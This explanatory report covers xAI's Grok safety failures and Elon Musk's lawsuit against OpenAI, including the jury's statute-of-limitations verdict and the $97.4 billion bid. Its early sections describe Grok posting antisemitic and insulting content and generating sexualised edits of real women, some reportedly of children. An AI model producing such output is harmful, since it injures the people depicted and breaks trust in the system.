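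A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, which had also insulted the country's president, and Poland's digital minister said he would report xAI to the European Commission. Within a week, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI and three other AI companies. xAI released Grok 4 the day after the posts, before it had explained them.

If xAI was right about the causes, both failures came from Grok's instructions. Yet in the Grok 4 report a few weeks later, xAI described instructions in the system prompt as its main safeguard against deception and political bias. Such instructions are easy to add and fairly effective, but one bad edit can remove them. By Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI was combining them with safety training and separate filters.

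The largest failure began in late December 2025, after X made it easy to edit pictures with Grok. Users asked it to undress women in photographs, or to put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

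xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. Five days later X said it would stop everyone from using Grok there to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations. On 22 January Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable", citing poor age checks and failing moderation. Apple's app store listed the Grok app as suitable from the age of 13.

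xAI had updated its safety framework on 30 December, while this was going on. In it, the company presented Grok's place on X as a safety advantage, because it could watch the public use Grok and respond quickly. The first restriction came ten days later.

The framework's numerical limits could not have caught the problem, because they applied only to answers about weapons and to lying under pressure. xAI had also tested Grok 4 with harmful requests, including ones about child abuse material, and it had refused nearly all of them, but those tests covered only its written replies. Grok 4.6 produces only text, so its perfect score on child safety doesn't show whether the image tools are safe. At release, it also wasn't available in Grok's consumer apps or on X, where the earlier failures had happened.

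Lawsuits over Grok's images have continued. In August 2026 a proposed class action accused xAI of further training Grok on abusive images that Grok itself had made, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. New Mexico has sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reported on 1 December that New Mexico accuses them of ignoring staff warnings and says Grok made sexual images of real children in the state. No court has yet tested these allegations. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, called SpaceX's disclosures to investors about Grok's legal risks "unvarnished".

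### Founders and safety staff who left

Like New Mexico, former xAI engineer Devin Kim claims that the company ignored its staff. Kim, who left in September 2025, sued xAI in a California court in June 2026, saying it had fired him for raising safety concerns. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) notes that he now runs a think tank on AI safety. He says he repeatedly warned about bias and other risks, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, adds that he feared Grok would encourage discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. Neither xAI nor SpaceX had commented when that report was published.

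Kim filed the suit days before SpaceX listed its shares, when it would embarrass the company most. But both of his fears have some outside support. Grok made its antisemitic posts while he worked there, and the sarin test took place shortly before he left.

The safety team was small to begin with. CNN reported in January 2026 that three of its members had left in the weeks before the image scandal, and that Musk had complained internally about too many restrictions on Grok. The next month, a former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI. Musk answered such criticism by saying that safety was everyone's job and he didn't want a powerless department that existed to reassure outsiders. That approach works well at some companies, but somebody still needs the time and authority to delay a release, and xAI published nothing to show who had them.

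By the end of March 2026, news outlets had reported that all 11 of Musk's xAI co-founders had also left. Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would back AI safety research, among other things, and Jimmy Ba left in February 2026. The co-founders' reasons for leaving varied, and one cited illness, so the departures aren't evidence of a dispute over safety. But they leave Musk with fewer senior colleagues who could overrule or restrain him.

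### Musk and xAI on regulation

Musk's strongest support for regulation came in August 2024, when he said California should probably pass SB 1047. He said it was "a tough call" that would upset some people. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans, submit to outside audits and be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue them if a model caused a catastrophe.

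In August 2024, Musk endorsed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, which matched his 2023 requests on audits and liability. His endorsement also set him against OpenAI, which opposed the bill and which he was suing. But the bill would have applied to xAI too, which was then building the Colossus supercomputer to train larger models, so supporting it could have worked against his own interests. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

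In July 2025 xAI agreed to sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. It called the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts of the rules "profoundly detrimental to innovation". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while Meta refused to sign any of it. xAI wrote its current framework to fit the safety chapter, and most of the improvements in it, such as the four risk areas, follow the code. Regulation of the kind Musk had called for therefore seems to have made his company more careful.

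In California, xAI is fighting a different law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of the data they train AI on. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and violate its freedom of speech. A federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. On 18 November 2026, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit appeals court to reverse that decision, and the court had published no ruling ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). California argues that the law serves an important public interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

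The suit doesn't directly contradict Musk's earlier requests. The pause letter was about dangerous systems and did not ask companies to disclose their training data. Someone can consistently want strict rules against catastrophes and few rules about copyright or data. xAI's choices in Europe reflected the same distinction.

xAI's trade secrets argument is harder to accept in full, because the company already publishes a similar summary for the European market. *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5, update for Grok 4.6* discloses that xAI used more than 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text), including scientific and legal documents, source code and posts from X. California may require details that Europe doesn't, but xAI has already made the general outline public.

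xAI has been less open with the people whose data it uses. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of a December 2025 comparison of AI developers, gave it zero for how clearly it tells users that it trains models on their data. FLI has also graded the company's safety practices poorly.

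## What did the lawsuit against OpenAI claim, and what did the courts decide?

Musk accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of turning a charity he had funded into a business that enriched them and Microsoft. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claims. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a duty.

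### The restructuring that Musk challenged

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. On 11 March 2019, it announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit subsidiary that offered employees and investors a capped return. OpenAI then moved all its employees to the for-profit side, along with "substantially all" of the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed.

According to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the cap on investors' profits was "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would share in the remaining profits only after investors had received that much. Microsoft made three large investments between 2019 and 2023, each with its own limit.

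| Date | Microsoft invested | Most it could get back |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising by 20% a year from January 2025 |

In total, Microsoft could get back at least $92 billion on its $13 billion investment. Once the last limit on its returns began to rise, it would double about every four years, so it might never have reduced what Microsoft received in practice. The 2019 deal also gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI couldn't release that model as open source.

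In the second step, in October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft received 27% of it and the nonprofit 26%, but the nonprofit kept the right to appoint the directors.

Musk had gone to court to stop a more drastic plan. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had wanted to free the business entirely from the nonprofit board's control. Altman had discussed the idea with Microsoft as early as February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, but Musk continued the lawsuit.

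### From 26 claims to two

Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024, alleging that OpenAI had broken a founding agreement with him. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that he had no legal claim even if his allegations were true. Musk withdrew the suit on 11 June, the day before the hearing on that request.

On 5 August he sued again in federal court. By November his complaint contained 26 claims, some on behalf of xAI. They included fraud, racketeering and antitrust violations. He also asked for a preliminary injunction to block OpenAI's conversion until the case was decided at trial.

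In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. Musk had to show that he was likely to win, but she wrote that whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She also pointed to evidence that Musk had himself considered such a change.

But she added that if his donations had created a trust, "the balance of equities would certainly tip toward plaintiffs," meaning that letting a wrongful conversion go ahead would do more harm than stopping it. The heading of one forum comment, *A judge has ruled that on the merits Musk is probably correct*, overstates this, because she hadn't found that there was a trust. She did think the public interest justified an early trial on that claim, and offered one for the autumn. She didn't expect the whole case to be ready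 until 2027 or 2028.

In April 2025 the judge split the case into two phases and put xAI's claims in the second. On 1 May she dismissed several of Musk's own claims, including false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty. OpenAI had answered the advertising claim by arguing that Musk couldn't have relied on statements he had written himself, according to Midpage. She also rejected his claims of racketeering, self-dealing and breach of an express contract that year.

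The judge let Musk continue with a claim that OpenAI had broken an implied contract, which is one that the parties show by their conduct rather than state. She later made him choose between that claim and one for unjust enrichment, and in October he chose unjust enrichment. He was then no longer asking the court to enforce the founding agreement, the centre of his first lawsuit, as a contract.

OpenAI then asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. A judge can grant this only if there is no real dispute about the important facts, and must read the evidence in the way that most favours the other side. On 15 January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers found real disputes on all four of Musk's remaining first-phase claims against OpenAI: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment and two kinds of fraud.

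Musk dropped both fraud claims himself. Fortune (2026) reported that three days before jury selection, the judge agreed to his request to "streamline" the case, which left two of the original 26 claims. He no longer had to prove that Altman and Brockman had knowingly lied to him, or that he had reasonably believed them. But he also gave up the claims for which Brockman's private notes, with their line about what would be "a lie", were most useful.

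The trial began on 27 April and lasted three weeks. Musk testified on three of the first four days. One of his expert witnesses was Stuart Russell, whose research Musk's 2015 gift had supported. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what Russell could discuss, Gonzalez Rogers said existential risk was outside the scope of the trial. The jury had to consider what Musk had given, on what terms, and when he learned that OpenAI had changed.

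### Could a donor sue at all?

A donor who thinks a charity has misused a gift often has no right to sue. Traditionally, the state's attorney general brings such cases on behalf of the public. OpenAI made two arguments that Musk lacked standing, the legal right to bring a claim.

The first concerned donors in general. In a 1964 case called *Holt*, the California Supreme Court allowed people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust to sue as well, partly because attorneys general can't easily police every charity alone. The people suing in that case were trustees. Courts often rely on a summary of trust law called the *Restatement of Trusts*, and whether a donor also qualifies depends largely on which edition a court follows. The 1959 edition doesn't allow the settlor, the person who creates a trust, to sue to enforce it, but the 2012 edition does.

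OpenAI said that no California court had endorsed this change, and that a federal judge must apply state law as it stands. Gonzalez Rogers replied that California courts regularly look to the newer edition. She also relied on the 2005 UCLA professorship case. OpenAI said that the donor in that case, unlike Musk, could have got its money back, but she pointed out that this was wrong.

OpenAI's second argument was about the donor-advised funds and the fiscal sponsor through which Musk had given money. OpenAI relied on *Pinkert*, in which a donor sued Charles Schwab's charitable fund for charging excessive fees. A federal appeals court threw that case out, and OpenAI read the decision to mean that someone who gives up ownership of money in return for a tax deduction can't sue over it later.

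Gonzalez Rogers thought OpenAI was applying the Pinkert case too broadly. Pinkert had no right to advise the fund about the money it took in fees, whereas Musk had a right to advise his funds on where to send grants and had used it to send money to OpenAI. Many donors now give through such funds, and she worried that if they all lost the right to sue, many charitable trusts would have only the attorney general to enforce them.

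Her reasoning on that last point is persuasive but new. OpenAI said that no court had let a donor to such a fund sue the charity that the fund later paid, and she cited no case in which one had. Because she is a trial judge, her ruling doesn't bind other courts, and OpenAI could raise the point again if the case reached an appeals court.

### The two claims the jury heard

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, for breach of charitable trust. He had to show that his gifts had created a trust and that the people responsible for it had broken its terms. Molo told the jury that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity". OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt answered that Musk "didn't get his way at OpenAI" and sued only after founding a competitor, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

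The two sides disagreed about what Musk's gifts were for. OpenAI described its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It argued that donations couldn't pay for that, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could raise enough money. If Musk had simply given money for that mission, the subsidiary might have been a sensible way to pursue it.

A jury that accepted Musk's two conditions, that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source, would have had trouble reconciling them with what OpenAI did. The nonprofit was still in charge, but its staff and nearly all its intellectual property had moved to a company with investors, and that company had licensed a model exclusively to Microsoft. But Musk had no written agreement setting out those conditions.

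Gonzalez Rogers defined unjust enrichment as receiving a benefit and unjustly keeping it at someone else's expense. It doesn't require a trust or a contract. If a bank mistakenly pays your salary into a stranger's account, for example, the stranger has to give it back even though you had no agreement. Musk brought this claim against the same three defendants and OpenAI Group PBC.

OpenAI objected that Musk had never expected anyone to pay him for his donations. The judge answered that this matters when someone sues over unpaid services, but Musk was claiming that OpenAI had taken his money on an understanding and then ignored it.

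Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting a breach of duty, which required proof that Microsoft actually knew of the breach and gave substantial help. His best evidence was an email that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, wrote in March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left OpenAI's board. Altman had told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture, and Scott wrote that he couldn't imagine OpenAI's big donors had paid to gather talent so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back."

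Scott had anticipated the objection Musk later raised in court, but he was guessing at what donors thought. OpenAI had promised in its contracts with Microsoft that the deals broke no obligation to anyone else. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Musk had never told him the investments violated any commitment. Gonzalez Rogers had let this claim against Microsoft go to trial but rejected two others.

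### What Musk asked for

Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. He also wanted money, which Fortune put at up to $134 billion shortly before the trial and at $150 billion after the verdict.

Either figure is more than 3,500 times the $38 million he had donated. He wanted the defendants to hand over what they had gained from turning the charity into a business, rather than repay his donations with interest. By 2026 the business was worth far more than all the donations the charity had ever received.

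In April 2026 Musk asked for any award to go to OpenAI's charitable arm. This made the claim fit its legal theory better, because a donor who enforces a charitable trust is protecting the charity's property and has no right to take it for himself. The order he wanted would still have forced the company to reorganise and replace its leaders, and part of the money would have come from a business in which the same charity owned 26%.

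### Why the suit was late

Both claims were subject to a time limit, counted from when the claimant knew or should have known of the harm. The limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment, according to FindLaw. Musk filed the federal suit on 5 August 2024, so the first claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, of the harm before 5 August 2021. The cutoff for the second claim was 5 August 2022.

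Counting from the state suit Musk withdrew wouldn't have changed much. The first cutoff date, three years before filing, would have moved to the end of February 2021, but OpenAI relied mainly on events between 2017 and 2020, before that date.

OpenAI first pointed to Musk's deposition, in which he said that in 2017 he "started to suspect that he was being swindled" and began to think the other founders' real goal was a closed company making as much profit as possible. He stopped his quarterly gifts that year. This evidence alone isn't enough to show that he knew of a breach, because OpenAI had no for-profit arm yet, and Altman and Brockman later reassured him that they wanted to continue with the nonprofit.

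The evidence from 2018 and 2019 is much stronger. On 31 August 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet for OpenAI LP, and on 6 March 2019 he sent a draft of the public announcement. Musk replied to neither, but on 11 March he asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in "the for-profit arm of OpenAI", so he knew by then that it existed. Four months later Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment.

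In September 2020 Musk complained on Twitter that the GPT-3 licence seemed "like the opposite of open". He was already saying publicly that OpenAI was no longer open, eleven months before the earlier of the two cut-off dates. One of the two conditions he later claimed was that OpenAI be open source.

Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and hidden how much it had changed. A charity can properly have a small for-profit arm that raises money for it, as when a museum runs a shop. Musk said he had no objection to that kind of arrangement, and discovered only later that the business had taken over the nonprofit.

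Musk had some good evidence for this. In a March 2019 message, Altman wrote that investors were "clear that they should never expect a profit." Gonzalez Rogers found nothing to suggest that Altman had told Musk how high the cap was, or that nearly all of the nonprofit's assets had moved to the new company. Someone who read only the message could have thought that investing was close to philanthropy, but the cap allowed investors to make more than $250 billion.

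Musk was less consistent about when he found out. Before the trial, he said it was in 2023, when OpenAI announced Microsoft's $10 billion investment. At the trial, he said it was in 2022, after he learned that OpenAI was valued at $20 billion. The 2023 date was hard to reconcile with his private complaint to Altman in October 2022. Either date would have made both claims timely if the jury had believed that he couldn't have known sooner.

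That was a difficulty for Musk, because the limitation period also depends on what he should have known. It starts once a claimant has good reason to think that a promise is false, and he has to use that time to investigate rather than wait for the full story. Musk had the term sheet, an adviser, Shivon Zilis, on OpenAI's board, and enough money to hire any lawyer. If his gifts were conditional on OpenAI staying a nonprofit, the announcement of a for-profit arm was an obvious time to ask what it would own.

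The jurors presumably regarded the later deals as further stages of a change that Musk already knew about, and evidently didn't think each one deserved a separate deadline for suing. A defender of Musk could still say that some of the worst steps came later, and that each might deserve its own deadline if it was a separate wrong. Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, and the second half of the restructuring took place more than a year after Musk sued.

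### The verdict

The nine jurors reached a unanimous verdict in less than two hours, Michigan Public (2026) reported. They found that the statute of limitations barred both the trust claim and the unjust enrichment claim. They then skipped the remaining questions, as the verdict form instructed, Chakraborty writes in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, so they did not decide whether Altman, Brockman or OpenAI had done anything wrong.

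They also skipped two of OpenAI's other defences, laches and unclean hands. Laches is an unreasonable delay that harms the other side. Unclean hands is the rule that someone who has behaved badly in a matter can't ask a court for fairness in it. OpenAI argued that this rule applied because Musk had tried to hire away its staff to create a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

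FindLaw says the jury found that Musk knew before 2021 that OpenAI was no longer a nonprofit, which is slightly more than the verdict form shows. The jury's two answers establish only that each claim was late. They don't identify the document or event that started the limitations period, and jurors may have had different ones in mind.

The jury was advisory, so its verdict needed the judge's approval to take effect. She immediately accepted it as the court's own and dismissed the claims that day, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Law360 added that she would also issue a written ruling. The claim that Microsoft had helped with a breach also failed, because it depended on the claim for the breach itself, Local News Matters explained.

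In January Gonzalez Rogers found that the evidence about timing was open to dispute. In May she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" and that she had been ready to dismiss on the spot. These positions are compatible because in January she had to give Musk the benefit of every reasonable doubt, and weighing his account against the emails was a matter for trial.

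Musk had told the jury that a verdict making it "okay to loot a charity" would destroy charitable giving in America. The jury did not decide that looting a charity was okay. Donors can still reasonably worry that a charity that changes slowly may never take one step big enough to make them sue, and that the deadline for suing may pass before the whole change is visible. They would be better protected if they put their conditions in writing at the start, along with a right to see how the charity is meeting them.

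Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* lists other issues that the verdict left open, including whether an informal understanding between founders can substitute for a written gift agreement. Musk had dropped his implied contract claim in October 2025, so even a victory might not have fully settled that question.

### The appeal and the claims that remain

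Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, PBS reported. His lawyer said only that he reserved the right to appeal. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Elon Musk Loses Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings about what someone knew and when, though they readily correct legal errors.

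The advisory jury slightly complicates any appeal by Musk. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that such juries are rare and that their verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. An appeals court would therefore review the judge's own finding. But nine jurors unanimously agreed with that finding, which could make it harder to argue that it was unreasonable. Musk might do better to argue that she applied the wrong legal test for when the time limit for suing began.

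The dismissal still stood in early December 2026. It isn't clear whether Musk had by then filed the appeal he promised. Unresolved claims may have delayed the appeal, because a losing party normally can't appeal until the court has dealt with every claim, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on some of them.

The verdict covered only the first phase. In January the second phase still included antitrust and unfair competition claims against OpenAI, as well as counterclaims accusing Musk of unfair competition and of wrongfully interfering with business OpenAI could expect to win. The jury heard none of these claims, and neither side has made clear whether it will pursue them.

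In 2025 two of Musk's companies, X and xAI, also sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas, accusing them of conspiring to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled in September 2026 on undisclosed terms. The case against OpenAI is due to go before a jury in Fort Worth in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. The case concerns competition between businesses, so the jury will not have to judge Musk's donations or the promises of 2017.

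## Did the lawsuit protect a charity or hinder a competitor?

Musk's lawsuit probably protected the charity a little, and it would have greatly hindered a competitor if he had won everything he asked for. His motives were almost certainly mixed. He complained about OpenAI's direction before he had his own AI lab, but in February 2025 he tried to buy OpenAI's assets for a group that included xAI.

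At the trial, each side attributed the lawsuit to only one of these motives. Musk presented himself as defending OpenAI's original safety mission, while Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the jury in his opening statement that it was "too late now to gin up something to harm a competitor," Time (2026) reported.

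### Who agreed with Musk?

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, asked to file an amicus brief, a submission to the court from people who aren't parties to the case. They argued that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. Fortune reported that one of them called Altman a "person of low integrity" and accused him of lying to staff about how much he knew of agreements that barred departing employees from ever criticising the company.

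The twelve had worked at OpenAI and had no obvious stake in xAI, though at least one had moved to Anthropic, another OpenAI competitor. Their brief is good evidence that Musk's complaint was reasonable. It is much weaker evidence of why he made it, since people can support a claim without sharing the claimant's motives.

The same is true of the nonprofits that took his side. In December 2024, Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, supported his request to block the conversion, with backing from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. OpenAI later subpoenaed Encode to look for links to Musk. Many other charities wrote to the attorneys general to oppose OpenAI's plan but took no part in Musk's case.

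### Who kept the nonprofit in control?

The charity's biggest gain came in May 2025, when OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit board's control of the business. OpenAI said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It didn't credit Musk, but it was unlikely to do so while he was suing it.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had more power over OpenAI than Musk did. Both states oversee its nonprofit, which is incorporated in Delaware and based in California. Either attorney general could have gone to court to stop the conversion without having to prove that a donor may sue. By the end of 2024, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had told the federal court that she was reviewing the plan. Musk had asked the court to block the plan, but it refused two months before OpenAI changed course.

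His suit still put pressure on OpenAI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied his request in March but offered an early trial on the charity claim, and on 1 May, four days before OpenAI's announcement, she let some of his main claims continue. OpenAI said in its counterclaims that recent investors had insisted on terms that would free them from some funding commitments, or let them take their money back with interest, if the company failed to simplify its structure. A lawsuit that might delay the restructuring for a year or two therefore gave OpenAI a reason to compromise even if it expected to win.

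Musk had also written to both attorneys general several times, starting around the time he filed the federal suit. According to OpenAI, he wanted them to force the nonprofit to auction its assets. His letters may have drawn their attention to the restructuring, but charities and former employees were also writing to them.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, declined to join Musk's suit in April 2025. His office said it didn't see how the suit served the public interest. Bonta was already negotiating with OpenAI and had little reason to share the work with a plaintiff whose demands he couldn't control, so his refusal doesn't necessarily reflect a judgement on Musk's motives. He and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, got more from OpenAI than Musk did. They allowed the restructuring in October 2025 only after OpenAI made further promises, including that the company's directors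 would consider only its mission, and not shareholders' returns, when deciding about safety and security.

The attorneys general probably did the most to bring about OpenAI's May 2025 decision, and Musk's suit made it harder for OpenAI to resist them. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how it would have acted under only one of these pressures.

Musk kept suing after OpenAI agreed to keep its nonprofit in control, so that concession alone didn't satisfy him. A plaintiff who cared only about the charity could also have continued, because OpenAI was replacing its capped profits with ordinary shares, whose returns have no cap.

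### The $97.4 billion bid

On 10 February 2025, six days after the hearing on his request to block the conversion, Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board an offer of $97.375 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The bidders were xAI and a group of investors, several of whom had large stakes in Musk's other companies. OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer on 14 February.

The bid is hard to reconcile with the lawsuit. Musk was telling the court that OpenAI's founding documents dedicated its property to charity and barred private gain. If the board had accepted the bid, that property would have gone to private investors, including xAI, OpenAI's direct competitor.

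Musk may have made his public offer of $97.4 billion to protect the charity. A nonprofit that gives up control of a business should receive what that control is worth, but OpenAI's board was responsible for both the nonprofit and the business, so nobody was bargaining hard on the charity's behalf. The offer would have made it awkward for the board to accept much less. Consistent with Musk's stated aim, his lawyers said two days later that he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan, according to an Axios report that OpenAI cites.

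But a higher price for the charity would also have left less for the investors OpenAI needed, so the bid could hurt OpenAI even if the bidders never paid anything. OpenAI alleges this and calls the offer a "sham". It says the letter included no proof of financing, none of the investors had examined the business, and OpenAI's board had to pay for legal and financial analysis of an offer it didn't believe was genuine.

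OpenAI's most damaging detail comes from Ron Baron, one of the bidders and an investor in several of Musk's companies. Baron told CNBC that he had done very little work on the bid and had committed $5 million, about 0.005% of the price. By OpenAI's account, he suggested that the aim was to obtain "discovery", the evidence parties must hand over in a lawsuit, and get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. OpenAI is summarising a television interview in its own favour, but Baron had no reason to make the bid look less serious than it was.

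OpenAI also argues, much less convincingly, that the price was a joke about 974 Praf, a character in Iain Banks's science fiction novel *Look to Windward*. Musk has named SpaceX vessels after Banks's spaceships, so this isn't absurd, but 97.375 has the digits 974 only when rounded to 97.4.

The bid came up at the trial by accident. Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* that Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document during his cross-examination, which opened the way for potentially damaging evidence about the offer. Gonzalez Rogers then questioned Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, herself. Birchall said he didn't remember discussing the bid with Musk or Shivon Zilis, according to reporting by The Verge quoted by Reece (2026). The reporters had the impression that Musk's side hadn't given OpenAI proper evidence about the bid before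 the trial. It would be strange to forget discussing an offer of almost $100 billion, but we can't infer the offer's purpose from Birchall's answer.

In hindsight, the charity did better by refusing the offer from Musk's group. In January 2026 OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake in the restructured company at about $130 billion, a third more than the group had offered, and the nonprofit still controls the company. Part of the difference is because OpenAI had become more valuable in the meantime.

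### What would a victory have done for xAI?

Three weeks before the trial, Musk asked that any award go to OpenAI's charity. This was a real concession, since he was seeking up to $134 billion. If the business had paid all of it, the charity's 26% stake would have lost about $35 billion in value, but the charity would still have gained about $99 billion overall.

The concession removed Musk's personal gain from the award but not xAI's, because OpenAI's business would have lost the money wherever it went. Musk was also still asking the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to unwind the for-profit structure, which Bloomberg thought might threaten OpenAI's existence. xAI would have benefited from all of this without receiving any damages. The concession is also less persuasive because Musk made it more than two years after he first sued, when a jury was about to hear OpenAI call him a jealous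 competitor.

xAI had been a plaintiff in the federal case too, with claims that had nothing to do with the charity. It accused OpenAI and Microsoft of an illegal boycott. When Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the conversion, she found "no direct evidence" of a boycott agreement, Law360 reported. Someone suing purely to protect a charity wouldn't need to bring a competing company and its antitrust claims into the case.

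OpenAI says that Musk had already mixed the two roles in the spring of 2023. His personal lawyer demanded confidential documents from OpenAI, presenting him as a worried former donor and director. When OpenAI tried to restrict their use, the lawyer said it would "regret this conversation". OpenAI complains that Musk never disclosed that he was secretly building a competitor, but it overstates the secrecy. It dates the access to the documents to around the start of May, and by then the press had reported the registration of X.AI and Musk had described his planned chatbot on Fox News. Still, Musk was using his past donations to justify a request for internal documents from a company he was competing with.

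OpenAI also cites Musk's 2017 plan to move its work into a for-profit company under his control. In Brockman's notes of a call that September, Musk says they must explain the change and "not lose moral high ground". The plan is strong evidence that he didn't object to profit in principle, but weaker evidence about his motives in 2024, because in 2017 he was trying to run OpenAI and had no rival lab to help.

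Musk's most awkward testimony about xAI concerned distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Under cross-examination on 30 April 2026, he was asked whether xAI had done this with OpenAI's models to train Grok. He called it a general practice among AI companies. When pressed on whether that meant yes, he said "Partly" and added that using other companies' models to validate one's own was standard.

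OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, so this was embarrassing for Musk, who had accused OpenAI of taking what didn't belong to it. But it is poor evidence of why he sued. A laboratory that learns from OpenAI's models loses something when those models stop improving, although it would probably gain more by winning OpenAI's customers.

### xAI's own suits against OpenAI

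Musk and his companies filed four lawsuits against OpenAI in about 19 months. The first two, in February and August 2024, were about the charity, while the two in 2025 were openly about competition.

In September 2025 xAI accused OpenAI of taking trade secrets, including source code, through engineers hired away from xAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026 but let xAI try again. The new version focused on Xuechen Li, a former senior xAI engineer, and Lin dismissed it for good on 15 June. She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential about Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). At most, xAI had described OpenAI passively receiving information, which isn't misappropriation under federal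 trade secret law.

xAI gave notice on 13 July that it would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) records. Such appeals often take a year or more. Hours later OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs, arguing that the case "should never have been filed," reported Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. Under the trade secrets law, a winning defendant can recover its fees if the other side sued in bad faith, so this request puts xAI's motives directly at issue. Losing twice isn't proof of bad faith, though. Four days before OpenAI made its request, Apple had also sued it over trade secrets, so xAI isn't the only company with this sort of complaint.

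The antitrust case in Texas has gone better for Musk. X and xAI claim that Apple shut out other chatbots by building only ChatGPT into the iPhone's AI features, and they want billions of dollars in damages. In November 2025, Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case. He gave no reasons and said his order wasn't a judgement on the merits, according to The Star's *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now* (2025).

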